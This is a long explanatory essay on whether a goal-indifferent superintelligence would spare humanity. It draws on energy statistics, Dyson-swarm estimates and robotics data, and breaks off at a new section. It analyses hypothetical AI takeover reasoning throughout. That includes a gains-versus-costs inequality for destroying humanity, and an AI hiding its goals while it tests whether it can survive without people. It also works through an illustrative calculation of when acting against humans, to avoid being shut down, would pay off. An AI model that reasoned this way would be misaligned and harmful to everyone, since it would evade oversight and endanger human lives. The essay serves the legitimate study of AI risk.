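# Would a superintelligent AI spare humanity for purely instrumental reasons?

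## What is the argument for restraint, and what must be true for it to work?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and engineering. Much of the debate over whether to build one concerns what it would do to people if its designers failed to make it care about them. Some researchers expect it to kill everyone. Others argue that it would have no reason to, because humanity's power stations and grids are small compared with what it could build for itself, so fighting over them would waste its effort. This argument does not depend on whether the AI is kind or cruel.

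AI developers do not yet know how to reliably give a system the goals they intend, a problem that researchers call alignment. If self-interest alone led a superintelligence to spare humanity, people might lose control of the future when alignment failed, but they would survive. "Restraint" here means any course of action that leaves most people alive, even if they lose power over their future.

### Where the argument comes from

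The argument has no standard text. It appears in blog posts and forum threads, often in a sentence or two. Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian software entrepreneur who says he is not an AI researcher, gave a fuller version in his 2015 essay "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias". He argued that species mostly fight when they need the same things, and that a thinking machine does not need what people need. It could settle near the poles, where the cold would cool its hardware, or in space, where sunlight is strong and constant. Because it does not age, a voyage of several centuries would not be a hardship. World of Weird Things' blog reply, *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (May 2015), compared this to how people treat bees. People who build a launch pad may destroy a hive or two, but they have no hostility toward bees and remove only as many as they must.

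The LessWrong post *economic topology asi and the separation equilibrium* (2025), by a user writing as mkualquiera, recasts the case in economic terms. It describes a "separation equilibrium", a stable end state in which the human and AI economies run side by side with so little contact that people living long afterwards might feel as if superintelligence had never happened. Asteroids, the outer planets and sunlight in space hold far more of what both sides might want than Earth does, and a war over Earth's share would use more resources than fetching the same materials elsewhere.

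*The Limits to AIs*, an essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the chatbot Claude, compares the boundary between AIs and people to a treeline. Trees shade out grass up to the height where they can no longer grow, and grass covers the slopes above. AIs would likewise take the places where solar panels work best, deserts and especially orbit, and leave most of the Earth's surface to people.

The shortest version of the argument is that the Solar System is large, so superintelligences will leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attributes this argument to effective accelerationists, a loose movement in favour of rapid AI development, and sets out to refute it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

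### The argument in steps

Put together, these versions come to something like this:

1. An AI needs energy, whatever else it wants.
2. A superintelligence can build an energy supply larger than humanity's.
3. Taking humanity's supply by force would be costly.
4. A rational agent does not pay more to get less.
5. Therefore a superintelligence leaves humanity alone.

Each premise is plausible on its own, and there is certainly more sunlight to collect than people now use, but the premises fit together poorly. "Paying more to get less" assumes a choice between two goods, whereas a superintelligence could build its own supply and take the grid as well. It would have to decide whether it would gain more than it lost by taking the grid, and the size of the other supply does not settle that.

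The conclusion that a superintelligent AI would leave humanity alone also implies that people would stay free as well as alive, and even the friendlier versions of the argument do not guarantee freedom. When a commenter asked whether the AI would need to interfere with people, mkualquiera answered that it would if they started building new superintelligences to serve the human economy, since those could compete with it for resources. Humanity could survive under a permanent ban on building advanced AI that others enforced, but it would not be fully free. In Bardi's version, humans keep the temperate and polar regions, but with the minerals mined out, a smaller population and quite possibly a farming economy.

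### What "rational" means here

This argument uses "rational" in a narrow sense, to describe how an agent pursues its final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "wants" means only that the agent's choices steer towards the goal, whether or not it feels anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. That AI would have an instrumental reason to acquire computers, because it would value them only as a means of calculating pi.

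Instrumental rationality is the skill of choosing the means that best serve one's final goals, whatever those goals are. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a man who cares about his own pain unless it will occur on a future Tuesday. If this man books all his dental work for Tuesdays, he is planning well for his goals, even though his preferences may seem absurd to us.

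According to the orthogonality thesis, which extends this point to machines, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. But it means we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that killing people is wrong and therefore refrain. Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

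Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such agents to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel at some point (*Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Bostrom's list of intermediate goals includes survival, keeping final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The case for restraint relies on this claim for its first premise, that an AI needs energy whatever else it wants. But the same claim implies that the AI also has an instrumental reason to acquire land and raw materials, including much of what people live on.

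An indifferent AI is one whose final goals give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. For example, people matter to the pi calculator only if they speed up or slow down its calculation. The argument has to work for this kind of AI, because an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them regardless of the energy figures, and one that hated them would not spare them on the basis of those figures.

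### Three conclusions that people run together

"It would be irrational to destroy us" can mean at least three things:

- Destroying humanity for its power grid is irrational.
- Destroying humanity for any reason is irrational.
- AIs with nearly any final goal would see this.

The premises about energy support the claim about the grid, but not the claim about every reason. A developer who can buy copper cheaply will not demolish a house for its pipes, but she may well demolish it for the land. Showing that each possible motive is too weak by itself is also not enough, because a single act can serve several motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid is worth 1 unit to an AI and that a successful attack on humanity would require it to give up 3. The AI would not attack for the grid alone. But if the same attack would also free land and materials worth 2 and remove a threat, which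 is worth another 2, the AI would gain 5 and still give up only 3, because it attacks only once.

The claim about AIs with nearly any final goal needs further support, because instrumental convergence does not directly establish it. In Bostrom's account, we can predict that an AI will pursue certain intermediate goals, but not which actions it will take to pursue them. Restraint is a course of action, so whether it serves a given AI depends on that AI's circumstances as well as its goals. Bostrom accepts that people might arrange matters so that the pi calculator does best by promoting human welfare. He adds that if destroying humanity later became a way to get more decimals, its behaviour would change at once. An argument for survival therefore has to hold at every stage of the AI's existence.

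Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be better at recognising its true instrumental reasons. A superintelligence will therefore probably notice whether restraint or destruction is its best policy, so its intelligence alone is no reason to expect one over the other.

### The comparison that decides the matter

For an indifferent AI the whole question comes down to one inequality. Destroying humanity pays if

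**R + T + H > C + L + P**

The terms on the left are the gains. R is the value of the resources that destroying humanity would free, such as land, sunlight and metals. These include human bodies, since Bostrom remarks in a footnote that people might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". T is the value of the time saved by using what is on Earth. One commenter on the separation post objected that anything in space is harder to reach for an AI that starts here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a plan that takes a week also has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. H is the value of removing the threat that humans will shut the AI down or build a rival to it.

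The terms on the right count against the act. C covers the energy and equipment the act would consume, the damage to things the AI would rather keep, and the chance of failure. L is the value of the services the AI would lose when people are gone, beginning with the work of those who keep the power on. Some services might stay useful for longer, and Bardi suggests that living cells could remain a better source of certain organic compounds than anything AIs can make in space. P covers the penalties that any third party with enough power would impose on an AI that had wiped out its makers, including any payment it would withhold.

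Each of the six terms measures the difference in expected progress towards the AI's final goals between destroying humanity and the best plan that leaves people alive. That baseline matters a lot for H, because killing people would add little to the AI's safety if it could disarm them and govern them securely. The inequality has no term for the value of human lives, because an indifferent AI gives them none.

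The inequality also leaves out the AI's total wealth. The argument for restraint is persuasive mostly because Earth is so small compared with everything else a superintelligence could own. R may therefore be a tiny fraction of the AI's holdings, but even a tiny gain decides the matter if the downsides are smaller still. This is roughly Yudkowsky's objection to the claim about the Solar System. The argument needs a reason to think that C, L and P stay large enough to outweigh R.

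The conditions for restraint may not always hold, because the terms change as the AI grows. A young AI depends on people for power and repairs and might lose a fight with them, so L and C are high. But H and T may be high too, since people could still switch it off and it has no supply of its own yet. World of Weird Things argues that conflict is likelier than separation at this stage, because people control the space and energy the AI would need and may refuse to part with them. The same blogger doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine. mkualquiera says separation would fail if resources were short early on, if people held a resource with no substitute, or if the AI's goals specifically required things that people value. mkualquiera thinks all three unlikely, but calls the transition extremely dangerous and says nothing guarantees that people will get through it safely. The premise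 that a superintelligence can build a larger supply than humanity's describes a mature AI, so it doesn't show that people would survive the earlier stage.

### Killing on purpose and killing by side effect

The discussion so far has assumed that an AI would end humanity deliberately, killing people because their deaths serve it, for instance by ending a threat. An AI could also do something else that kills people as a side effect, like the bees under the launch pad, and not change course. Yudkowsky and Soares have this in mind when they write that the issue is "not malice, but indifference".

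Bardi describes the same thing on a planetary scale. He begins with a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the microbe *Paramecium* into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out without the other needing to attack it. AIs that covered the land with solar panels would compete with farming in the same way, and people would risk being "paneled out". Bardi expects the treeline to prevent this, but it marks only where expansion becomes less convenient for AIs, and he concedes that they could panel over the cloudier land as well, at lower efficiency. By the end of his essay he relies instead on the hope that AIs will be merciful and remember who made them, but an indifferent AI would have no such feelings.

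Restraint requires more of the AI when the danger is a side effect than when it is deliberate killing. An AI that might kill people deliberately can spare them by doing nothing, and whatever it would lose in an attack is a reason not to attack. But if carrying on with its project would kill people, it has to give up some resources or time to spare them. It might have to put its panels somewhere else, or leave a gap in a ring of solar collectors so that daylight still reaches Earth. The premise that the AI would lose a lot by taking humanity's supply by force offers little protection here, since the AI is not attacking anyone. It would help only if people noticed the danger in time and could resist effectively.

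One commenter on the separation post thought it at least as likely that a superintelligence would block out the Sun for "a year or ten" to gain computing power, and only afterwards learn how to get what it wants without ruining a biosphere. Another objected that, for a superintelligence, taking what humans have would barely count as competition. mkualquiera accepted this objection but hoped that if people were even slightly harder to dismantle than the rest of the Solar System, that would give them time.

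## How does humanity's power supply compare with the alternatives?

The argument for restraint assumes that a superintelligence can build an energy supply larger than humanity's. Enough energy is available, because the Sun puts out far more power than people use. But an AI can't use that power until someone has built the equipment to collect it, so it also matters what exists in 2026, what still has to be built and how long that will take.

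### The quantities

The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of 3.6 terawatts (TW), or 3.6 trillion watts. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that renewables produced 10,730 TWh, or 33.8% of the total, which implies a similar total of about 31,700 TWh.

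Electricity is only part of the energy people use. Fuel for vehicles, furnaces and heating brings the total to roughly 20 TW, though the exact figure depends on how statisticians count the heat that power stations waste.

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* cites an Energy Institute estimate of 788 TWh a year, an average of 90 gigawatts (GW), or about 2.5% of the total. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates about 485 TWh for 2025, or 55 GW. Both figures are smaller than the growth in global generation in 2025 alone, which the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* puts at over 850 TWh, or an average of 97 GW.

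Both figures for sunlight follow from one measurement. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre that faces the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. Earth intercepts a disc of light as wide as the planet, so it receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W (17 followed by 16 zeros). Clouds, ice and air reflect roughly 30% of this. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so multiplying 1,361 watts by the area in square metres of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit gives its total output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ W. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) uses the same figure in its design for collecting nearly all of that output.

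| Power supply | Watts | Multiple of today's grid | Doublings from today's grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity, 2025 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 1 | 0 |
| All energy people use | about 2 × 10¹³ | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 48,000 | 15.5 |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 105 trillion | 46.6 |

### Counting in doublings

The last column gives the number of times today's grid would have to double to match each supply (the base-2 logarithm of the multiple beside it). Sixteen doublings would make the grid about 65,000 times larger, so a gap of 48,000 takes just under 16. Matching the whole output of the Sun takes about 47.

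How long it would take for power use to match the Sun's output depends on how fast it grows. World electricity use grew by 2.8% in 2025. At that rate it doubles every 25 years, and it would match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 390 years and the Sun's total output in about 1,170. Solar generation has been doubling roughly every three years. If total power grew that fast, it would reach those levels in 47 and 140 years. Neither rate is guaranteed to continue, and solar power has grown this fast from a small base. But an AI that could automate mining and manufacturing might double its supply faster than people ever have.

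Almost all of the growth comes at the end. After 40 doublings, a civilisation would still collect only about 1% of the Sun's output. Even collectors that turned only a third of the Sun's light into useful work would fall just 1.6 doublings short of the full amount.

### Building a second supply on Earth

Solar panels with batteries are probably the quickest large supply to expand. Ember reports that solar farms generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, 636 TWh more than the year before. That increase equals an average of 73 GW, which could cover most of the Energy Institute's figure for data centres and exceeds the IEA's.

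Computers also need power at night. The world added about 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, enough to run 15 GW of computers through 16 hours without useful sunlight. That is about a sixth of the higher estimate of data-centre demand. Battery prices fell by 45% in the same year, so storage is likely to become less of an obstacle.

Matching the output of today's entire grid with solar power would take roughly 90,000 km² of panels, about the area of Portugal, if each square metre averaged 40 watts around the clock. If solar generation kept doubling every three years, it would reach that level in the mid-2030s. An AI with its own panels would also avoid the wait for a grid connection, which is five to eight years for large new data centres in the United States and Europe, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. But it would still need panel factories, which run on the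 existing grid.

Nuclear fission is a mature technology that supplies slightly more electricity than solar, though Ember expects both solar and wind to overtake it in 2026. A reactor runs day and night on little land, but it needs uranium mines, enrichment plants and very large steel forgings. China builds large reactors in five or six years, while several recent Western projects took more than ten.

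Fusion would run on more plentiful fuel, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid yet. Experimenters have produced more energy from a fuel capsule than their lasers delivered to it, though the lasers drew far more from the grid. Engineers still have to build a reactor that produces a steady surplus and survives its own radiation, so any date for fusion power is a guess. A superintelligence might solve the design problem quickly, but it would still have to build and test the reactors.

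Fuel supply limits fusion too. The oceans hold about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kg of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusing all of it would release enough energy to match today's grid for around 140 billion years. The Sun puts out the same amount in half a day. An AI could get a few hundred times humanity's power supply on Earth, but to get trillions of times as much it would have to collect it from the Sun.

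### Moving the computers into orbit

A solar panel in the right orbit stays in almost constant sunlight, with no clouds in the way. Agence France-Presse, in The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*, reports that it generates about eight times as much energy as a panel on the ground. This is plausible, since sunlight in orbit provides 1,361 watts per square metre, seven or eight times what typical ground receives averaged over day and night. Older proposals for orbital solar power would beam the energy down to Earth. The projects under way in 2026 would instead put the computers next to the panels and send down only data.

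SpaceX has the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to launch up to one million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all of its star's power. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, an illustrative assumption, a million of them would supply 100 GW, which is under 3% of what today's grid supplies. That output would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's.

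The plan depends on cheap launches. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC in March, relies on reusable rockets like Starship that could carry millions of tons to orbit each year. Starship was still making test flights in November. Space Insider estimates that launching a data centre of 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, would cost about $74,000 per GPU on SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket and $1,600 at the company's long-term target for Starship. In the filing, SpaceX gives a sample layout of 998,240 satellites and promises to deploy them in phases while it studies the effects on the atmosphere.

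The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but the FCC set some anyway. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half the planned satellites by 2038 and all of them by 2040, according to Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the company, has promised a first launch in late 2027.

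SpaceX's licence for a million satellites is weak evidence that it will launch that many. Only about 17,000 satellites orbit Earth today, and operators sometimes request more than they intend to build so that they can change the design later, according to a Reuters report in Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center Satellites* (2026). SpaceX once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink communications satellites and has just over 11,000 in space. Amazon, a competitor, has suggested that the new system could take centuries to deploy.

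SpaceX has been more cautious with investors. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* quotes the company's warning that the plans involve "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't show that SpaceX expects to fail. But there is still very little computing hardware in orbit. The startup Starcloud ran a single advanced GPU on a satellite in late 2025, and Google ran a processor in orbit in October 2026. Engineers have yet to show that large numbers of such chips can survive radiation, extreme temperatures and debris for years.

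Even if orbital computing succeeds, its power supply would stay small for a long time. SpaceWar describes the optimistic case for SpaceX's shares, in which the company starts deploying 100 GW of orbital computing a year in 2028. At that rate, matching today's grid would take 36 years.

### A Dyson swarm, starting with Mercury

A Dyson swarm is a very large set of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its light. Nobody has built any part of one. In *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm as a form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2022) prefers a swarm to a solid shell around the Sun.

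Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, designed a swarm in order to ask why we see no aliens. If a civilisation could easily gather enough power to send probes to other galaxies, the empty sky is harder to explain. Their method, exploratory engineering, asks what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build. They chose Mercury as the source of material because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Their timetable rests on five assumptions:

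- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into power delivered back to Mercury.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the power goes into throwing material into space, for example with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into processing it, or into waste.
- Turning material into collectors and moving them into place takes five years.
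- Half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

New collectors power further mining of Mercury, which provides material for more collectors. Under these assumptions, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

The paper's figures imply that a square metre of collector delivers about 3 kilowatts. Making another requires lifting nearly 8 kg of material off Mercury, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and only a tenth of the power goes into the lifting. A collector therefore gathers enough energy to make another in under three days, and enough to make more than 600 in five years. So the pace of construction depends mainly on the five-year processing delay, and a handful of rounds is enough to surround the Sun.

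The 31 years begin only once the machinery exists. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that people might have AI and self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia", and they assume that machines do all the work. No spacecraft has yet landed softly on Mercury. A superintelligence might shorten the wait considerably, but its first mining equipment would still have to come from factories on Earth.

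Heat may be a harder problem. The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this part of the paper in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and the paper's own figures give cause for concern. Pulling Mercury apart against its gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about 80 minutes, and today's grid would take 16 billion years to produce it. Suppose that half of this work happens in the last four years, and that a tenth of the power is used for lifting while the rest turns into heat on the planet. Mercury's surface would have to reach about 11,000 kelvin to radiate that much heat, almost twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even if nine tenths of the heat were released at processing plants in space instead, the ground would still be hotter than the Sun's surface.

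The design allows for collectors made of iron 0.5 mm thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg expect the actual mirrors to be a film about 0.001 mm thick on a stiffer frame. The film for the entire swarm would need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, so builders would not have to dismantle the planet. A Dyson swarm therefore looks physically possible, but the 31-year figure depends on a particular set of assumptions and is not a forecast.

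### What the grid is worth at the start

An AI that collected even a billionth of the Sun's output would have about 100,000 times the 3.6 TW that today's grid supplies, so losing the grid would matter little to it. Judged by size alone, the argument for restraint is correct that a mature superintelligence would have little use for humanity's power stations.

The grid gives a young AI with no power supply of its own a head start, because the panels, reactors and rockets it would need all come from industry that runs on grid power. The square kilometre of panels in the Mercury plan would deliver about 3 GW, and today's grid supplies about 1,200 times as much, which is roughly ten doublings. If an AI doubled its power supply every three years, starting with the grid instead of those panels would save it about 30 years. If it doubled its supply every month, it would save about ten months. The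 grid could therefore be worth a lot to an AI that is impatient or slow to expand, but much less to one that can grow quickly.

An AI could get this benefit without seizing the grid. Companies already build power plants and data centres for AI systems, and an AI could use that capacity while people remained in charge of it. The head start lasts only as long as someone keeps the grid running.

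## Could an AI keep running without the people who run the grid?

In 2026 people still do most of the work that keeps a grid running. They balance supply against demand, deliver fuel, replace failed transformers and run the factories that make new ones. An AI that killed them would soon lose its electricity. This is the strongest near-term reason to expect an AI to spare people, because it applies even to an AI that is indifferent to them and doesn't depend on how much energy the AI could eventually collect.

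### Why killing everyone could be suicide

An article by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, sets out this case. It responds to Yudkowsky's claim that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would probably follow, because it depends on people in three ways:

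- **Electricity.** People run the power stations. Countless parts can break, and other people make the replacements.
- **Chips.** GPUs last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and they are scattered around the world. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.
- **Hand skills.** Robot hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk to the AI considerably, but they wouldn't supply the skills. Most people have perfectly good hands and still find a trade hard to learn.

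A superintelligence might work out how to do all this itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone first would be risking its future on untested skills. Trying first would be risky too, because an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. AI Impacts does not claim that an AI could never hide such a test.

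The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them might not mind if it stopped running, though it would also have less reason to seize resources.

The AI may not need to test its self-sufficiency in secret, which weakens the point about detection. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, predicts that chip factories and their suppliers will race to automate as soon as AIs can do the work, since that would be faster and cheaper. Each automated plant would then test part of the AI's self-sufficiency openly, at the plant owner's request, and people might not treat these tests as a warning.

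### How long the power would stay on

Critics of the suicide argument reply that an AI wouldn't need the whole grid. Data centres use only a small share of the world's electricity, and most other demand would disappear along with the people. Critics add that solar panels last for decades, and that hydroelectric and nuclear plants can run for weeks or months unattended.

Lower demand would mean the grid has to supply less energy, but a fall in demand can also shut a grid down. Generators have to match demand from second to second. If demand falls faster than they cut their output, the grid's frequency rises, and plants disconnect to avoid damage. Voltage also tends to rise on lightly loaded lines. When British demand fell by up to a fifth in the 2020 lockdowns, the grid operator paid the Sizewell B nuclear plant to halve its output. In April 2025, rising voltage made plants in Spain disconnect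 one after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Crews took until the next morning to restore most of the supply.

How long a single plant could run depends on its type. These estimates are rough, since nobody has tried the experiment:

| Power source | What would probably stop it | Likely endurance |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Nobody refills the bunkers that feed the boiler | Hours to a day or so |
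| Gas | Pipeline pressure falls, or a fault shuts the plant down | Hours to weeks |
| Nuclear | The reactor shuts down automatically when the grid fails | Hours to days |
| Hydroelectric | Debris blocks an intake, or nobody resets a fault | Days to months |
| Solar with batteries, set up to run alone | Inverters and batteries wear out | Years |

A reactor needs new fuel only every 18 to 24 months, so the critics' figure of months is possible if the grid around it stays stable. Many hydroelectric stations have no staff on site, but operators watch them remotely and crews visit to maintain them. If the grid failed, most solar farms would stop even in full sunshine. Engineers design their inverters, which convert the panels' output into grid electricity, to switch off in an outage, partly to protect repair crews. Batteries with a different kind of inverter can keep a site running without the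 grid, but someone has to install them.

Critics also mention the nuclear batteries that power space probes. The one on NASA's Curiosity rover produced about 110 watts when new. A single H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, can draw more than six times that.

A large grid would therefore probably fail within hours or days, while a site prepared in advance could run for years. Such a site would not need to be large. Running 10,000 GPUs at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, would take 14 megawatts. About a third of a square kilometre of solar panels could supply that, at the 40 watts per square metre used earlier for solar farms. AI Impacts is right about an AI that acts without preparing, but a superintelligence would probably prepare first.

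### Rebuilding from a small base

Critics also say that an AI could do without a chip factory at first, as long as it was confident that it could build one before its existing chips wore out. It would inherit everything people had made, including spare parts, vehicles and warehouses full of unused electronics.

The lifespan AI Impacts gives for GPUs is plausible for chips in heavy use. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty GPUs or GPU memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs about 220 times. If every fault ruined a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year, and half would be gone after seven years. But an AI that ran a tenth of its chips at a time and kept the rest as spares could last 50 to 70 years, if chips in storage barely age.

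The AI would then have to rebuild industry before its existing equipment wore out. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with 50 capable robots and needs 10 million to run mines, power stations and chip factories. That takes about 18 doublings. If the robots could double their number every year, the AI would finish in about 18 years, well before its spare parts ran out. If each doubling took five years, it would need about 90 years and would probably fail.

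Chip-making would be the hardest part, because a handful of robots can't run a tiny version of the supply chain and expand it gradually. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much it would matter to lose the industry's unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Even if Lee is right, an AI with enough spare chips might have decades to restart production.

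### Robots in 2026

All of this assumes capable robots, and few exist yet. About 5 million industrial robots were working in factories at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. But most of the robots in Chinese factories, by far the largest market, are fixed, single-purpose machines, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. They still need people to bring them parts and repair them.

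Humanoid robots can move around places built for people, so they could in principle take over more of this work. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, about 90% of the world's total. Companies worldwide shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Most of the recent growth came from robots that greet or guide visitors in places like theme parks and shops. Factories and warehouses are mostly still testing humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes 13% of shipments in the first half of the year to manufacturing and 5% to logistics.

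One of the better factory trials is at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Its robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The robots succeed more than 98% of the time, but at 98% a robot would fail about once every half hour. The same report forecasts that humanoids in car manufacturing will need at least another eight years before they can do harder jobs such as welding and fitting wiring.

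*These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* (Jacobs) reports that UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, estimates its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker. A person also has to change the robot's hands between some tasks. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the American company Figure says its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. Robots may therefore improve quickly with better training, but none of these could keep a power station running without people.

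### How fast a robot workforce could grow

The research firm IDC (2026) expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to exceed 510,000 by 2030. To reach that from roughly 50,000 in 2026, shipments would have to double about every 14 months, and companies would have shipped about a million humanoids in total by then.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, including controlling robots. He uses US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and new factories are of little use without workers to staff them. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put nearly all its output into further growth. Binder calculates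 that its output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

Getting to that point would take longer. Binder expects that if such an AI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. These figures don't cover when the process would start, and Binder says current systems are not close to the AI he assumes.

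Binder argues that a few tasks only people can do would barely slow this growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the last one. But if an AI tried to survive without people, nobody would do that last task, and if the power supply depended on it, the power would eventually fail. An economy could therefore be 95% automated and growing explosively while its AIs still couldn't keep running without people.

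Lee expects this last stage to take a long time, because companies may find it cheaper to have a specialised robot do 99% of a job and pay a person for the rest than to build a robot that can do everything. He gives less than a 10% chance that AIs will be able to sustain themselves and expand without people within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, partly because a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and develop something closer to living cells, which could repair and copy itself. Lee's evidence comes mostly from delivery robots and self-driving cars, which spread slowly even after they worked well. That is a good reason to doubt short timelines for ordinary companies, but weaker evidence of how fast a superintelligence could solve the remaining engineering problems.

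### A reason to wait

If an AI depends on people to run the grid, then L in the first section's inequality, the value of the services it would lose without them, is very large. While L stays large, even an AI that wanted people gone would have a reason to keep them alive and to protect the workers it needed from accidents and epidemics.

But an AI may not need most people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AIs running, which is less than 1% of the world's population. Those people need others to grow their food and treat their illnesses, so an AI would need more people than that, but they might still be a minority. The workers might not be free, either. Cotra thinks AIs could take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee agrees that AIs could in theory run a society by making the decisions and directing workers through cameras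 and earpieces, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Depending on people also gives the AI a reason to become independent, since any long-term goal is safer if pursuing it doesn't require their cooperation. Companies are already paying to automate their work for profit, so the AI wouldn't have to pay to replace human workers just to be able to kill them. This weakens the objection, raised by some who argue that the AI would spare humanity, that replacing every worker for that purpose would be absurdly expensive.

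How long the AI would wait depends on the risks of acting early and the risks of waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would have a 60% chance of rebuilding successfully if people disappeared now, and a 95% chance if they disappeared in ten years. It would do better to wait only if its chance of surviving those ten years among people were above 63%, which means a risk of less than about 4.5% a year that they would shut it down or replace it. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon might act now, so needing people doesn't guarantee that it would spare them, even early on.

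Once machines can do all the work, an AI no longer needs people to keep its power on. It might still value human labour for other reasons, but the threat of a blackout would no longer deter it. AIs with very different goals might all show restraint while they depended on people, so their restraint would be weak evidence of what any of them would do afterwards. Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are irreplaceable. A cautious AI would keep waiting through that period, but people could not safely assume that it still needed them.

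## If larger energy sources exist, would an AI still use up Earth?

An AI that no longer needs people might still leave them alone if it could get all the energy it wanted elsewhere. The main objection is that an AI with a large power supply in space could still add to it by using a small one on Earth.

### Harvesting both

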